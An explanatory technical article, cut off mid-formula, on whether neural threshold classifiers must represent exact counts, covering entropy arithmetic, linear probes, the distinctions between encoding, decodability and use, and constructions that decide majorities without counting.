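# Whether threshold-based classifiers need to represent exact counts internally

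## Counts, threshold decisions and linear probes

A threshold-based classifier answers yes or no according to whether some quantity, often a count, reaches a fixed limit. For example, a mail filter might flag every message containing at least three banned words, or hold back outgoing mail with two or more credit card numbers in it. Google's *Enhance rules for advanced email content filtering with predefined detectors* describes a setting called "Minimum number of matches", which is how many times the chosen content must appear in a message before the rule acts.

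A filter that flags messages with three or more banned words will flag a message with five and a message with six. Whether anything inside the filter differs between the two cases depends on how the programmer wrote it. One program reads the whole message, counts the banned words and compares the total with three, so its memory ends up holding a five or a six. Another stops reading at the third banned word, so nothing in its memory distinguishes five from six. Their running times may differ, but the two programs give the same answer on every possible message, so nobody can tell from the answers alone which one is running.

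A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the network gives the right outputs on examples. Researchers can't read these weights like ordinary program code to see whether the network keeps a count, so they have to work from the intermediate values it computes on the way to its answer. They often use a linear probe, a small statistical model that estimates a chosen quantity from those values.

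### Fifteen items

In a small example, an input consists of 15 items, each marked or unmarked. The count is the number of marked items, and every value from 0 to 15 is equally likely. The classifier should answer yes when the count is at least 8, meaning that a majority of the items are marked.

Information theory measures what each of these quantities is worth in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of 16 equally likely counts takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, or four questions that each halve the remaining candidates. The decision carries 1 bit, because eight counts (0 to 7) give no and eight (8 to 15) give yes. The count fixes the decision, so the figures subtract cleanly:

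H(count) = H(decision) + H(count | decision), that is, 4 = 1 + 3.

H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify a value, and the bar means "given". The decision therefore leaves 3 bits of uncertainty about the count. Someone who hears only "yes" still faces eight equally likely counts and has a one-in-eight chance of guessing the right one.

These figures depend on how the inputs are generated. To make all 16 counts equally likely, one has to draw the count first and then choose at random which items to mark. If one tossed a fair coin for each item instead, middle counts would be much more common than extreme ones. Counts of 7 and 8 would each occur in about 20% of inputs, and a count of 0 in about one in 33,000. The count would then carry almost exactly 3 bits of information, and the decision would still provide 1 bit, leaving about 2 bits of the count undetermined.

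The subtraction also applies only to the answer, not to how a network computes it. A classifier that counts all 15 items computes 4 bits and then discards 3. The final answer needs only 1 bit, but this does not prove that a network can reach it without computing the other 3.

### Two meanings of "threshold"

The limit k on a count is part of the task. In the example k is 8, and changing it to 9 changes which answers are correct.

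Classifiers also have a threshold of another kind. Most trained classifiers produce a score, often a probability, and a separate rule turns the score into a yes or a no. Google's developer pages use a spam model as an example. An email that scores 0.9995 is very likely spam and one that scores 0.0003 very likely is not, but an email that scores 0.6 gets no label until somebody chooses the value above which emails are labelled spam. Calling this value the "cut-off" and reserving "limit" for k avoids confusion.

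The cut-off can move after training without any change to the network. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives the default as 0.5 for a probability and 0 for a raw score. In its insurance example, tuning lowers the cut-off to about 0.02, which changes the yes-or-no labels but not the probabilities. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) shows how to do something similar to a language model that chooses between two answers. The model computes a raw score for each answer, z₊ and z₋, and its probability for the positive one is σ(z₊ − z₋), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Adding a constant to one of the raw scores shifts the cut-off, and the model's answer is a single "threshold bit".

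A classifier for "at least 8" has a limit on the count and a cut-off on its score. How they interact depends on how much information about the count the score retains. A network whose score is σ(count − 7.5) gives 0.38 at a count of 7, 0.62 at 8 and 0.82 at 9. At the default cut-off of 0.5, it is a classifier for "at least 8". Raising the cut-off to 0.7 makes it a classifier for "at least 9" without retraining. A second network scores 0.01 for every count up to 7 and 0.99 for every count from 8 upwards. It agrees with the first on every input at the default cut-off, but no cut-off can make it a classifier for "at least 9", because 8 and 9 receive the same score.

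### Layers, activations and attention

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and produces a new list, which it passes to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is called its activation, and in current language models it often contains several thousand numbers.

A neuron, the simplest working part of a layer, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. For the 15 items, a neuron can take a 1 for each marked item and a 0 for each unmarked one, with every weight set to 1 and the constant to −7. The sum is then the count minus 7, so after ReLU the neuron outputs 0 for counts from 0 to 7, and the numbers 1 to 8 for counts from 8 to 15. If any output above zero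 means yes, the neuron gets every decision right. Its output is also different for each yes-count but the same for all no-counts, which preserves 2.5 of the original 4 bits.

Most language models are transformers, which process a text as a row of positions, one for each word or piece of a word, with a separate activation at each. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the internal workings of networks, describes the activations as a shared channel in which each layer reads the running list of numbers at a position and adds to it. An early contribution can persist to the last layer simply because nothing has cancelled it.

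Blocks of neurons work on one position at a time, while attention moves information between positions. At each position, the network computes a matching score for every position available to it and converts these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It then uses the weights to average the lists of numbers from those positions. If an attention step gives all 15 items the same weight, and the number at each item is 1 for a mark and 0 for none, the result is the count divided by 15, which is 0.467 for seven marks and 0.533 for eight. This is the share of items that are marked, so 16 marks among 30 items would also give 0.533. If every input has exactly 15 items, the share and the count are interchangeable.

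### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio introduced the "linear classifier probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to examine what individual layers contribute. In their experiments, classes were easier to separate with a linear rule at deeper layers. Language researchers then adopted the method widely. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the basic idea as training a classifier to predict some linguistic property from a model's internal representations. The method can also be applied to other properties, including counts.

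For the 15 items the procedure would run as follows. Generate 1,600 inputs, 100 for each count, and run the network on all of them. At one chosen layer, record the activation h for each input and write the true count beside it. Set aside 320 of the inputs. On the other 1,280, find the weights w and the constant b for which

predicted count = w · h + b

comes closest to the true count on average, where w · h means multiplying each number in the activation by its own weight and adding up the products. Throughout, the network itself stays as it was. Finally, apply the fitted formula to the 320 inputs that played no part in the fitting and measure how far off it is.

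Held-out inputs are essential because only they can show whether the probe has overfitted. If the activation has 4,000 numbers, the probe has 4,001 adjustable values, so it can generally match all 1,280 counts perfectly even when the activations have nothing to do with the count.

Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *RepProbe*, ran a count probe of this sort on models that answer questions about video. Each clip shows an action repeated between 1 and 20 times. They fitted the probe on 1,000 labelled clips, using the activation from which the model produces the start of its answer. They never used clips from the same source video for both fitting and scoring, since the probe could otherwise score better by recognising the scene. For Cosmos-Reason2-8B, the probe was off by 2.49 repetitions on average. A control probe, fitted to the same clips with the counts shuffled, was off by 6.57, about as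 bad as random guessing. Always answering 10, regardless of the video, would give an average error of 5 on clips spread evenly over 1 to 20. The probe's error is about half that, but it is still far from an exact count.

The term "linear probe" covers two designs, and the choice between them can change the result. One computes a single weighted sum and rounds it to the nearest whole number, as in the formula above. The other computes a separate weighted sum for each possible count and picks the count with the largest. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, tried both on models that take images and text, using synthetic images of one to nine objects, with 80% for fitting and 20% for scoring. The single sum did not recover the count reliably, especially from later layers. The probe with one sum per count scored above 80% on F1, a measure that penalises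 both misses and false alarms. They chose the best layer for each probe by its held-out score, which inflates the figures somewhat. A single sum works well only if the counts lie in order, at roughly even spacing, along one direction in the space of activations. A probe with a sum for each count can also recover counts from some other arrangements, such as a curve.

Restricting a probe to weighted sums limits how much it can compute itself. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which uses probes to detect errors in a model's reasoning, argues that a more flexible probe could reach high accuracy by learning complicated boundaries that correspond to no interpretable direction in the activations. Such a probe might do the counting itself, from raw traces of the individual items. A linear probe is less able to do this, but it can still add. If an activation holds the 15 marks side by side, as fifteen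 ones and zeros, a weighted sum with every weight equal to 1 gives the exact count, even though the network has not yet added anything up.

### What people conclude from probes

People use probes both to describe activations and as evidence of how a network reaches its answers. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, write that researchers in earlier studies were tempted to draw conclusions when a probe recovered some information, without showing that the model uses that information in its computations. The habit continues in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), which describes a linear classifier that used activations from one layer of the language model Llama-3-8B to tell true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. It takes linear probes to show that "the model is determining the truth of a statement" in the model's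 early to middle layers. This result shows that a weighted sum of the activations can separate the true statements in the test from the false ones with that accuracy, but it doesn't establish that the model itself works out whether a statement is true, or that it does so in those layers.

Barez and colleagues list inferences of this kind among the inappropriate uses of probing, along with the reverse mistake of concluding that a property is absent because a probe did badly. In *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, Su and Zhang (2026) accordingly treat as separate questions whether an activation carries a quantity, whether a given readout can recover it, and whether the classifier uses it.

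Count probes can also be misinterpreted if an auditor assumes, before fitting one, that the task requires counting. For a network trained on "at least 8", such an auditor will take a successful count probe as evidence of the network's method, and may take a failed one as a sign that the network relies on a surface feature correlated with the count. Without that assumption, a failed probe is what one would expect from a network that has kept the 1 bit it needs and discarded the other 3, and a successful probe may be decoding counts that no later layer uses.

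We can use logic and arithmetic to work out what must differ inside a classifier for it to answer "at least 8" correctly on every input, without examining any particular network. Learning what a probe for the count reveals about a trained network takes experiments, because a network may represent much more than its task requires.

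## What it means for a network to represent an exact count

"This network represents the count" can refer to encoding, decodability or use, three properties that Su and Zhang distinguish. In their review *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, found all three senses across their fields and declined to pick one as the real meaning of "representation". Su and Zhang wrote their formal definitions to audit a benchmark on drone intentions, and the definitions need some adjustment to fit an exact count.

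### Encoding

Su and Zhang write φ(O) for the activation that a network computes from an observation O, and M for the quantity of interest. The activation encodes M if the mutual information between them is greater than some positive number δ. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing the activation reduces the uncertainty about M:

I(φ(O); M) = H(M) − H(M | φ(O)).

Nothing in this formula depends on a probe or any other readout.

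An activation encodes the count if it carries any information about it. In the 15-item example, a unit that is on for counts of 8 or more carries 1 bit about the count, so it encodes the count even though its activation is the same for 8 and 15. An exact count representation has to carry all 4 bits, so that H(count | activation) = 0 and two inputs with different counts never produce the same activation. Inputs with the same count can still produce different activations. There are 6,435 ways to mark 8 items out of 15, and a network may have a separate activation for each, as long as none of them also occurs for another count.

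### Decodability

A family of readouts decodes M if at least one readout in the family has an expected error below a chosen tolerance ε. Whether M can be decoded therefore depends on the activation, the family, the tolerance and the error measure.

Su and Zhang prove that encoding does not imply decodability. They draw M from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the activation be M². Squaring removes the sign, so any readout gives the same estimate for M as for −M. The best estimate is always 0, with an average squared error of 1, the same as if the activation were ignored. Their calculation of the mutual information between M and M² contains an error, because it subtracts a discrete entropy (log 2, for the missing sign) from the continuous entropy of M, and the two are not on the same scale. The mutual information is infinite, but their conclusion stands because it only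 requires the information to be positive.

Whole numbers avoid the problem. Take six items, three on the left and three on the right, and let D be the number of marks on the left minus the number on the right. D runs from −3 to 3, and suppose that all seven values are equally likely. If the network keeps only the absolute value |D|, then

I(|D|; D) = log₂ 7 − 6/7 ≈ 2.81 − 0.86 = 1.95 bits.

The missing 6/7 of a bit is the sign of D, which is worth 1 bit in six cases out of seven and nothing when D is 0. The activation carries about 70% of the information about D, but the best estimate under squared error is still always 0, and the average squared error is 4, the same as without the activation. The activation does help if a readout is scored only on whether its output equals D exactly. Always outputting +|D| is correct in four cases out of seven, while a blind guess is correct in one.

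No readout can recover a sign that the network has discarded. An exact count representation keeps all the information about the count, so a lookup table from activations to counts would always work. Decoding can fail only if the chosen family of readouts excludes such tables. For example, suppose a network places the 16 counts evenly around a circle and its activation is the two coordinates of a point on that circle. The best single weighted sum is typically off by about 2.8 marks, largely because 15 sits next to 0. A probe with one weighted sum for each possible count makes no mistakes, because each sum can measure how closely the activation points towards that count's place on the circle.

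A disagreement about how language models encode written numbers depended on the same choices. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) compared linear probes with more flexible ones, found no clear advantage for the flexible ones in average squared error, and concluded that the encoding was linear or nearly so. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) instead required probes to recover the exact integer. They used each model's input embeddings, the vectors with which it starts processing text, for the integers from 0 to 999, and tested probes on integers left out of the fitting. Probes that rounded a single weighted sum did much worse than a probe built on sine and cosine waves, which was nearly perfect for most of the models. The wave probe is also linear in the activation, since it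 computes one weighted sum for each candidate integer, with the weights tied together by a wave pattern. It did badly on one model, OLMo 2 32B, even though that model made errors on only 0.05% of additions. These experiments concern reading a number, not counting items, but they show that whether the same activations are "linearly decodable" can depend on the type of linear probe and the precision required.

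Researchers disagree about which family of probes to use. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, because every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information and a more accurate one gives a tighter bound. Khoshnoodi and Bargal restrict their count probe to weighted sums because the video model's output stage applies weighted sums to the same activation, after rescaling it. The output stage could therefore read any count their probe recovers. The most accurate probe is best for estimating how much information an activation encodes, while a probe matched to the next stage of the network is best for finding out what that stage could read.

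### Use

In Su and Zhang's definition, a classifier f uses M if

P(f(O) | do(M = m₁)) ≠ P(f(O) | do(M = m₂))

for some pair of values m₁ and m₂. The "do" means that somebody sets M to a value, as opposed to collecting cases in which M happens to have it. They show that decodability does not imply use with an activation made of two independent numbers, M and Z, and a classifier that answers according to the sign of Z. One can read M off without error, but changing M never changes the answer.

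This definition is too easy to satisfy for threshold decisions. M is a fact about the input, so do(M) means marking or unmarking items. Raising the count from 7 to 8 changes the output of every correct classifier for "at least 8", so every such classifier uses the count in this sense. The same is true of a mail filter that checks for at least three banned words, even if it stops reading at the third and never computes the total.

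Testing whether a classifier uses a count it holds internally requires changing the activations that encode the count. Suppose the last layer contains both the exact count and a yes-or-no bit, and the output depends only on the bit. Overwriting the stored count then can't change the answer, even though marking another item in the input can. The classifier doesn't use the count at this layer, although the count can be decoded from it perfectly. From here on, a classifier "uses" a count at a layer if overwriting the count there can change the output.

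Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, ran a test of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. The model has to break lines in fixed-width text, and its activations track the number of characters since the last break. In one prompt, the line was 42 characters long. The researchers replaced the part of the activation associated with 42 with the average for other counts, and this changed whether the model broke the line.

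Overwriting a stored count is a limited test if researchers check only the classifier's yes-or-no answer. If a correct classifier for "at least 8" stores a count of 9 and researchers change it to 12, the answer should stay yes even if later layers read the stored number. To find out whether the network uses the difference between 9 and 12, researchers have to examine its score or the activations of later layers.

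Some philosophers also require that a representation be capable of being wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a version by Harding, whose criteria are information, use and possible misrepresentation. It rejects the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success. For example, a count that is always one too high still has 16 distinct states and carries the full 4 bits. If later layers compare it with 8, the classifier wrongly outputs yes for seven marks, but if they compare it with 9, every answer is correct. Encoding and decodability therefore cannot establish whether the stored number is a mistake, because that depends on how the rest of the network uses it.

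### Exact, approximate, capped and proportional counts

The 16 possible counts form 120 pairs of different values. An exact representation keeps every pair apart, and other representations merge some of them.

| Representation | Pairs of counts it keeps apart | Number of pairs, out of 120 | Bits about the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count | All | 120 | 4 |
| Count capped at 8 | All except pairs in which both counts are 8 or more | 92 | 2.5 |
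| Decision bit for "at least 8" | Pairs with one count below 8 and the other at 8 or above | 64 | 1 |
| Proportion, always 15 items | All | 120 | 4 |
| Approximate magnitude | Distant pairs reliably, neighbouring pairs poorly | No fixed number | Depends on the error |

A count capped at 8 is enough to decide "at least 8" or any lower threshold, while the decision bit works only for 8.

When the total number of items varies, different counts can give the same proportion, as with 8 among 15 and 16 among 30. A count of 8 also gives a different proportion among 15 items than among 30.

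An approximate magnitude has no sharp boundary between pairs of counts it can distinguish and pairs it can't. Suppose an activation equals the count plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing whichever count is nearer to the activation would give the wrong answer about 31% of the time for 7 and 8, but only 0.6% of the time for 5 and 10. A trained network usually has no random noise when it answers, so the error comes instead from inputs with the same count producing somewhat different activations.

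A readout can have high overall accuracy and still give only approximate counts. Gurnee and colleagues found that a single weighted sum predicted the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, accounting for 98.5% of the variance (R² = 0.985). A second set of probes, with one sum for each count from 1 to 150, was typically off by about 5 characters. In the 15-item example, the same R² would leave a typical error of about 0.56 marks. If the errors were normally distributed, rounding to the nearest whole number would give the right count only about 62% of the time. Showing that a network represents an exact count therefore requires reporting how often the readout is exactly right, preferably for each count separately.

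### Formats for an exact count

The simplest format is a single number that rises by a fixed step with each marked item. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, found this format in LSTMs, networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a state forward. They trained an LSTM to recognise strings of *a*s followed by an equal number of *b*s. One number in its state went up with each *a* and down with each *b*. The training strings had up to 100 *a*s, and the network stayed correct up to 256, after which small inaccuracies in the steps added up to an error of one in the count. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) reports perfect accuracy on nested brackets for an LSTM with only one such number in its state.

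A network can also devote one unit to each value, so that 16 units cover the counts from 0 to 15 and only one is on at a time. *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?* (Chen and Verguts, 2013) describes a proposed code in the brain where the units overlap, with each neuron responding most to one number and progressively less to numbers further from it. The paper contrasts this with summation coding, in which neurons fire steadily more, or steadily less, as the number grows. *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area* (Roitman, Brannon and Platt, 2007) reports summation coding in monkeys shown displays of 2 to 32 elements, and suggests that these graded responses might provide input to neurons tuned to particular numbers.

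In a thermometer code, the units in a row switch on one after another as the count rises, so the sum of the row is the exact count. *Codes for Metastability-Containing Addition* (2026), which deals with digital circuits, writes 3 on a row of four as 1110. Fifteen units cover the counts from 0 to 15, and a count of 8 turns on units 1 to 8. Each unit is a threshold decision, so unit 8 alone shows whether the count is at least 8. Deleting units 9 to 15 leaves a count capped at 8.

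The last format is a curve through several dimensions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of its variation in six dimensions. They argue that 150 positions on a line would be either too close together to tell apart or spread over an enormous range of values, while 150 separate dimensions would take up too much of the activation. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart with a few dimensions and moderate values. El-Shangiti and colleagues tested for the simplest such curve, a circle, using a probe that projects the activation onto a plane and reads the count from the angle. It did about as well as their probe with one sum per count.

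All four formats can hold the same information. A single weighted sum can recover the count directly from the line or the thermometer code. It can also recover the count from the one-unit-per-value format if each unit's weight equals the value it represents, but in general it can't recover the count from a curve.

### The raw input and other hard cases

The list of 15 marks, before any layer has processed it, meets the definition of an exact count representation. The marks determine the count, and a linear probe can add them up. Pimentel and colleagues argued more generally that the activations of BERT, a language model, contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the original sentence, provided no two sentences share an activation. Processing cannot add information about the input, and they concluded that the field needs a definition of how easy information is to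 extract.

Representation is often defined as linear decodability. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals contain an object's identity in a form that takes a lot of further processing to decode. Linear decodability therefore distinguishes the retina from later stages of vision. It doesn't help with counts, because a linear probe recovers the count equally well from a layer that has counted the marks and from one that has only passed them along.

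The raw input contains more information than a dedicated counter does. With all counts equally likely, the 15 marks carry about 12.3 bits, of which 4 give the count and 8.3 say which items are marked. A single number that holds the count carries only the 4. It seems sensible to say that the raw input *determines* the count, and to keep "represents" for a layer in which some part of the activation holds the count without the individual marks. This is a choice of terminology, but without it every network that receives the items represents their number. In a transformer, the position of the probe also matters. If each item has its own position in the text, the input at the final position contains none of the marks, so if a probe recovers the count there, attention must have brought either the count or the marks to that position.

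A layer that holds the share of marked items p and the number of items n encodes the count exactly, as p × n. If n is always 15, a weighted sum recovers the count as 15p. If n varies, no weighted sum can recover it, because a weighted sum gives p a fixed weight, while an increase of 0.1 in p means 1.5 more marks among 15 items and 3 more among 30. If the layer held the logarithms of p and n instead, their sum would be the logarithm of the count. To test whether the network combines the two numbers, one could hold p at 0.4 and change the stored n from 15 to 30, which raises the implied count from 6 to 12. If the threshold lies between those counts, a network that combines the numbers correctly should switch from no to yes, while one that uses only p will give the same answer both times.

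For these reasons, a claim that a network represents the count should specify the layer, the readout, the property and the inputs it covers. The network described earlier has a single ReLU neuron and answers yes when the count minus 7 is above zero. Its input determines the exact count. The neuron has a different value for each count above 7 but is zero for all other counts, and the output shows only whether the count is above 7. The classifier uses the neuron's value, since changing it from 1 to 0 changes the answer, although changing it from 2 to 5 does not. Whether this network represents the count therefore depends on which layer is meant.

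## Threshold decisions made without an exact count

A classifier can decide "at least 8" correctly on every input without representing the exact count. The correct answer depends only on which side of the threshold the count falls, so it is the same for 8 marks as for 15. Because a layer has to preserve only the differences between inputs that affect the output, a network may treat all counts from 0 to 7 alike and all counts from 8 to 15 alike.

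The premise about layers follows from a more general result. *A Mathematical Theory of Interpretation* (2026) proves that one can recover a quantity from a readout if and only if all states with the same readout have the same value of that quantity. If two inputs give the same activation, later layers will compute the same answer for both, so the classifier can be right on both only if they have the same correct answer, though their counts may differ.

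The argument shows only what is possible. Some tasks require a network to keep the count, and training may leave a network with a count it doesn't need.

### Sums with unequal weights

Even if a network has to add something up to find out whether enough items are marked, its sum doesn't have to contain the count. The sum is the count if a neuron gives every item a weight of 1, but the weights can differ.

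A neuron can detect whether at least 2 of 5 items are marked using the weights 1, 1, 1, 1.5 and 1.5. It outputs yes if the weights of the marked items sum to 2 or more. One marked item contributes at most 1.5 and two or more contribute at least 2, so the neuron classifies all 32 possible inputs correctly.

| Marked items | Possible sums | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 1, 1.5 | No |
| 2 | 2, 2.5, 3 | Yes |
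| 3 | 3, 3.5, 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 4.5, 5 | Yes |
| 5 | 6 | Yes |

A sum of 3.0 can come from the two heavier items or from the three lighter ones. The answer is yes in both cases, but the count differs, so no readout of the sum alone can recover the count on every input. A readout that also had access to the five items could tell the two cases apart. Su and Zhang exclude such readouts from their definition because outside information could make up for anything the activation lacks.

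The neuron's sum retains almost all the information about the count. Dividing it by 1.2 and rounding to the nearest whole number gives the right count for every sum except 3.0, which only two inputs produce. Dividing 3.0 by 1.2 gives 2.5, and rounding that either up or down gives the right count for one of the two inputs. A linear probe could therefore be right on 31 of the 32 inputs, about 97%, even though the sum does not represent the count exactly.

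For "at least 8 of 15", any weighted sum with a fixed cut-off that gets every decision right also determines the exact count, even if the weights are unequal. Given any two inputs with different counts, unmarking the items marked in both leaves them with no marked item in common, so the one with fewer marks has at most 7. If the other has fewer than 8, marking the same extra items in both can bring it to exactly 8, and there are always enough unmarked items left to do this. The correct answer is now yes for the input with more marks and no for the other, so the input with more marks must have the larger sum. It also had the larger sum at the start, because every step changed both sums by the same amount. A higher count therefore always gives a larger sum, so inputs with different counts never have the same sum.

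The objection is therefore correct for a single neuron deciding an exact majority, but it fails again for "at least 7 of 15". Suppose eight items have a weight of 1, seven have a weight of 8/7, and the cut-off is 7. Any six items add up to at most 6.86 and any seven to at least 7, so every decision is right. But the sum doesn't always determine the count, because seven heavy items and eight light ones both add up to 8.

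### Detectors for groups of items

A network with more than one neuron can decide whether most items are marked without representing the exact count. For "at least 2 of 3", it can use three neurons, one for each pair of items. Each has two weights of 1 and a constant of −1, followed by ReLU, so it outputs 1 if both items in its pair are marked and 0 otherwise. A final neuron answers yes if any of the three outputs 1.

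With no marks or one mark, all three pair detectors output 0, so the counts 0 and 1 produce the same activation. Two marks switch on one detector and three marks switch on all three, but the OR outputs 1 in both cases. Neither the detectors' outputs nor the final answer represents the exact count.

The result depends on taking the detectors' outputs after ReLU. Before ReLU, each detector's value is the number of marks in its pair minus 1, and the three values add up to twice the count minus 3. A linear probe on those values would recover the count perfectly, but no probe on the outputs after ReLU could distinguish a count of 0 from a count of 1.

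The same design works for "at least 8 of 15", with one detector for each group of eight items, but the 6,435 detectors it needs make it impractical. Inputs with 7 or fewer marks activate no detectors, 8 marks activate one, 9 activate nine, and 15 activate all 6,435. The detector outputs therefore carry 2.5 bits about the count, which the OR reduces to the 1 bit of the decision. The network always decides an exact majority correctly, although no layer after ReLU holds the exact count.

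### Proportions

Transformers can lose the count in another way, because attention averages values instead of adding them. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) shows that a single attention step with equal weights is enough to recognise a majority. The weights are equal when all the parameters that compute the matching scores are set to zero. Both that paper and *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) found that one-layer transformers can also learn the task from examples.

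*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that attention retains only the ratio of ones to zeros if the network has no information about position and every position can attend to every other. All the zeros then start with one list of numbers and all the ones with another. At every layer, attention computes a weighted average that depends only on the ratio, so the strings "10" and "1100" produce the same representations.

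This is enough to decide whether more than half of the symbols are ones, since the answer is no for both "10" and "1100". It isn't enough to decide whether there are at least two ones, which is true only of "1100". Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) make the point in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* with an input written out twice, which doubles every count but leaves the averages the same. They note that the problem affects counts and not proportions. It doesn't arise in the running example, where every input has 15 items.

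A network can also compare two counts through their proportions. In the construction from *Counting Like Transformers* (2024), attention at position i computes C/(i + 1), where C is the number of earlier symbols of a given kind, and a separate step compares two of these values at the same position. Dividing both counts by i + 1 doesn't change which is larger, so the network can compare them without recovering either count.

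In principle, the proportion is enough for a majority decision, but a network has to store it more precisely as inputs get longer. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) analyses majority decisions in a model without position information. At a given length, the attention output depends only on the count, and the model has to place its boundary between the values for the two counts closest to half. With equal attention weights, these values are 7/15 and 8/15 for 15 items, a difference of 0.067. For 1,001 items they are 500/1,001 and 501/1,001, a difference of 0.001. If the network stores them in bf16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, both round to 0.5 and the network can no longer decide correctly.

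### One divided by the count

Yehudai and colleagues give a construction in which attention produces the reciprocal of a count. The task is to report how many times the last symbol of a sequence occurs in it. The last position gives every matching symbol, including itself, a score of T and every other symbol a score of 0. If there are c matches among n symbols, attention converts the scores into a weight for each match of

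e^T / (c·e^T + n − c) = 1 / (c + (n − c)e^(−T)).

For large T this is close to 1/c. A marker on the last position then lets the network copy its own attention weight into the output, so the next block of neurons receives approximately 1/c.

To output the count, the network still has to convert 1/c into c. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a block of ReLU neurons can do this accurately enough to distinguish the counts only if the number of neurons grows in proportion to n. A threshold decision doesn't need the conversion, because c is at least k exactly when 1/c is at most 1/k. For "at least 8", a count of 7 gives 1/7 ≈ 0.143 and a count of 8 gives 1/8 = 0.125, so one neuron with a cut-off of 0.134 can separate them.

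Comparing reciprocals removes the need for more neurons, but T still has to grow with the logarithm of n. With seven matches among 1,000 symbols and T = 5, the non-matching symbols together take almost half of the attention. The weight for each match falls to 0.073, so the neuron would wrongly classify the count as "at least 8". With T = 10, the weight is 0.142 and the answer is correct.

This network represents the count exactly in the sense defined earlier, since every count gives a different reciprocal, but a single weighted sum cannot recover the count accurately. For counts from 1 to 15, the best formula of the form a + b/c is typically off by about 2.9, compared with 4.3 for always guessing 8. A probe with one weighted sum for each count could still identify all fifteen, because the reciprocals lie in order along a line.

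Exact reciprocals can also cause trouble in computer arithmetic. *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (2025) constructs attention layers that decide whether at least k nodes of a graph have some property. The construction is more complicated when the computer rounds 1/k upwards. It also uses a second attention step to check for the case in which no node has the property, because attention weights always add up to 1 and so don't fall to zero when nothing matches.

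### Approximate magnitudes

Given enough precision, the constructions so far can be right on every input. A classifier can also get most decisions right with only a rough estimate of the count. For example, it could use the noisy activation described earlier, which equals the count plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and answer yes if the activation is above 7.5. The count can be estimated by rounding the same activation to the nearest whole number, with anything below 0 treated as 0 and anything above 15 treated as 15.

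The yes-or-no decision is right about 95% of the time, but the rounded count is right only about 42% of the time. The activation carries about 2.1 of the 4 bits needed to identify the count.

| Count | Decision right | Rounded count right | Share of all wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 8 | 69% | 38% | 80.8% |
| 6 or 9 | 93% | 38% | 17.5% |
| 5 or 10 | 99.4% | 38% | 1.6% |
| 1–4 or 11–14 | Over 99.9% | 38% | Under 0.1% |
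| 0 or 15 | Over 99.9% | 69% | Almost none |

Rounding gives the wrong count whenever the error exceeds half a mark in either direction, which is equally likely at every count except the two extremes. The decision is wrong only if the error pushes the activation across 7.5. This takes an error of more than 4.5 at a count of 3, but just over 0.5 at a count of 7. About four in five wrong decisions therefore occur at counts of 7 or 8.

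The classifier's accuracy depends heavily on how often the test inputs fall near the limit. If the inputs come from 15 tosses of a fair coin, counts of 7 and 8 are common and the classifier is right only about 86% of the time. If the test leaves out counts from 5 to 10, the classifier is right about 99.995% of the time, while the rounded count is still right only 44% of the time. An almost perfect score on such a test is therefore very weak evidence that the network holds an exact count.

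### How people and networks judge "most"

Linguists and psychologists have studied a similar question about the word "most". The sentence "most of the dots are yellow" is true if more than half of them are, which for 15 dots means at least 8. A person can check this by comparing the number of yellow dots with the number of other dots, or by pairing each yellow dot with a dot of another colour until one kind runs out and seeing whether any yellow dots are left over. Pairing always gives the right answer and requires no numbers.

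*The Meaning of 'Most'* (Pietroski, Lidz and colleagues, 2009) tested how people judge whether most of the dots in a display are yellow. Twelve adults each completed 360 trials, in which they saw yellow and blue dots for 200 milliseconds, too briefly to count them. Each display had between 5 and 17 dots of each colour, in ratios from about 1:2 to about 9:10. Some displays scattered the dots at random. Others arranged them in pairs, either scattered or in two columns, and left the extra dots alone. If people made the judgement by pairing dots, the paired displays should have been easier.

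Accuracy fell as the two numbers became more equal, and it was about the same for random scatter, scattered pairs and columns of mixed colours. The results closely fitted a model in which a person's impression of n dots varies normally around n, with a standard deviation of w × n. The chance of correctly picking the larger of two numbers, n₂ over n₁, is then

Φ((n₂ − n₁) / (w√(n₁² + n₂²))),

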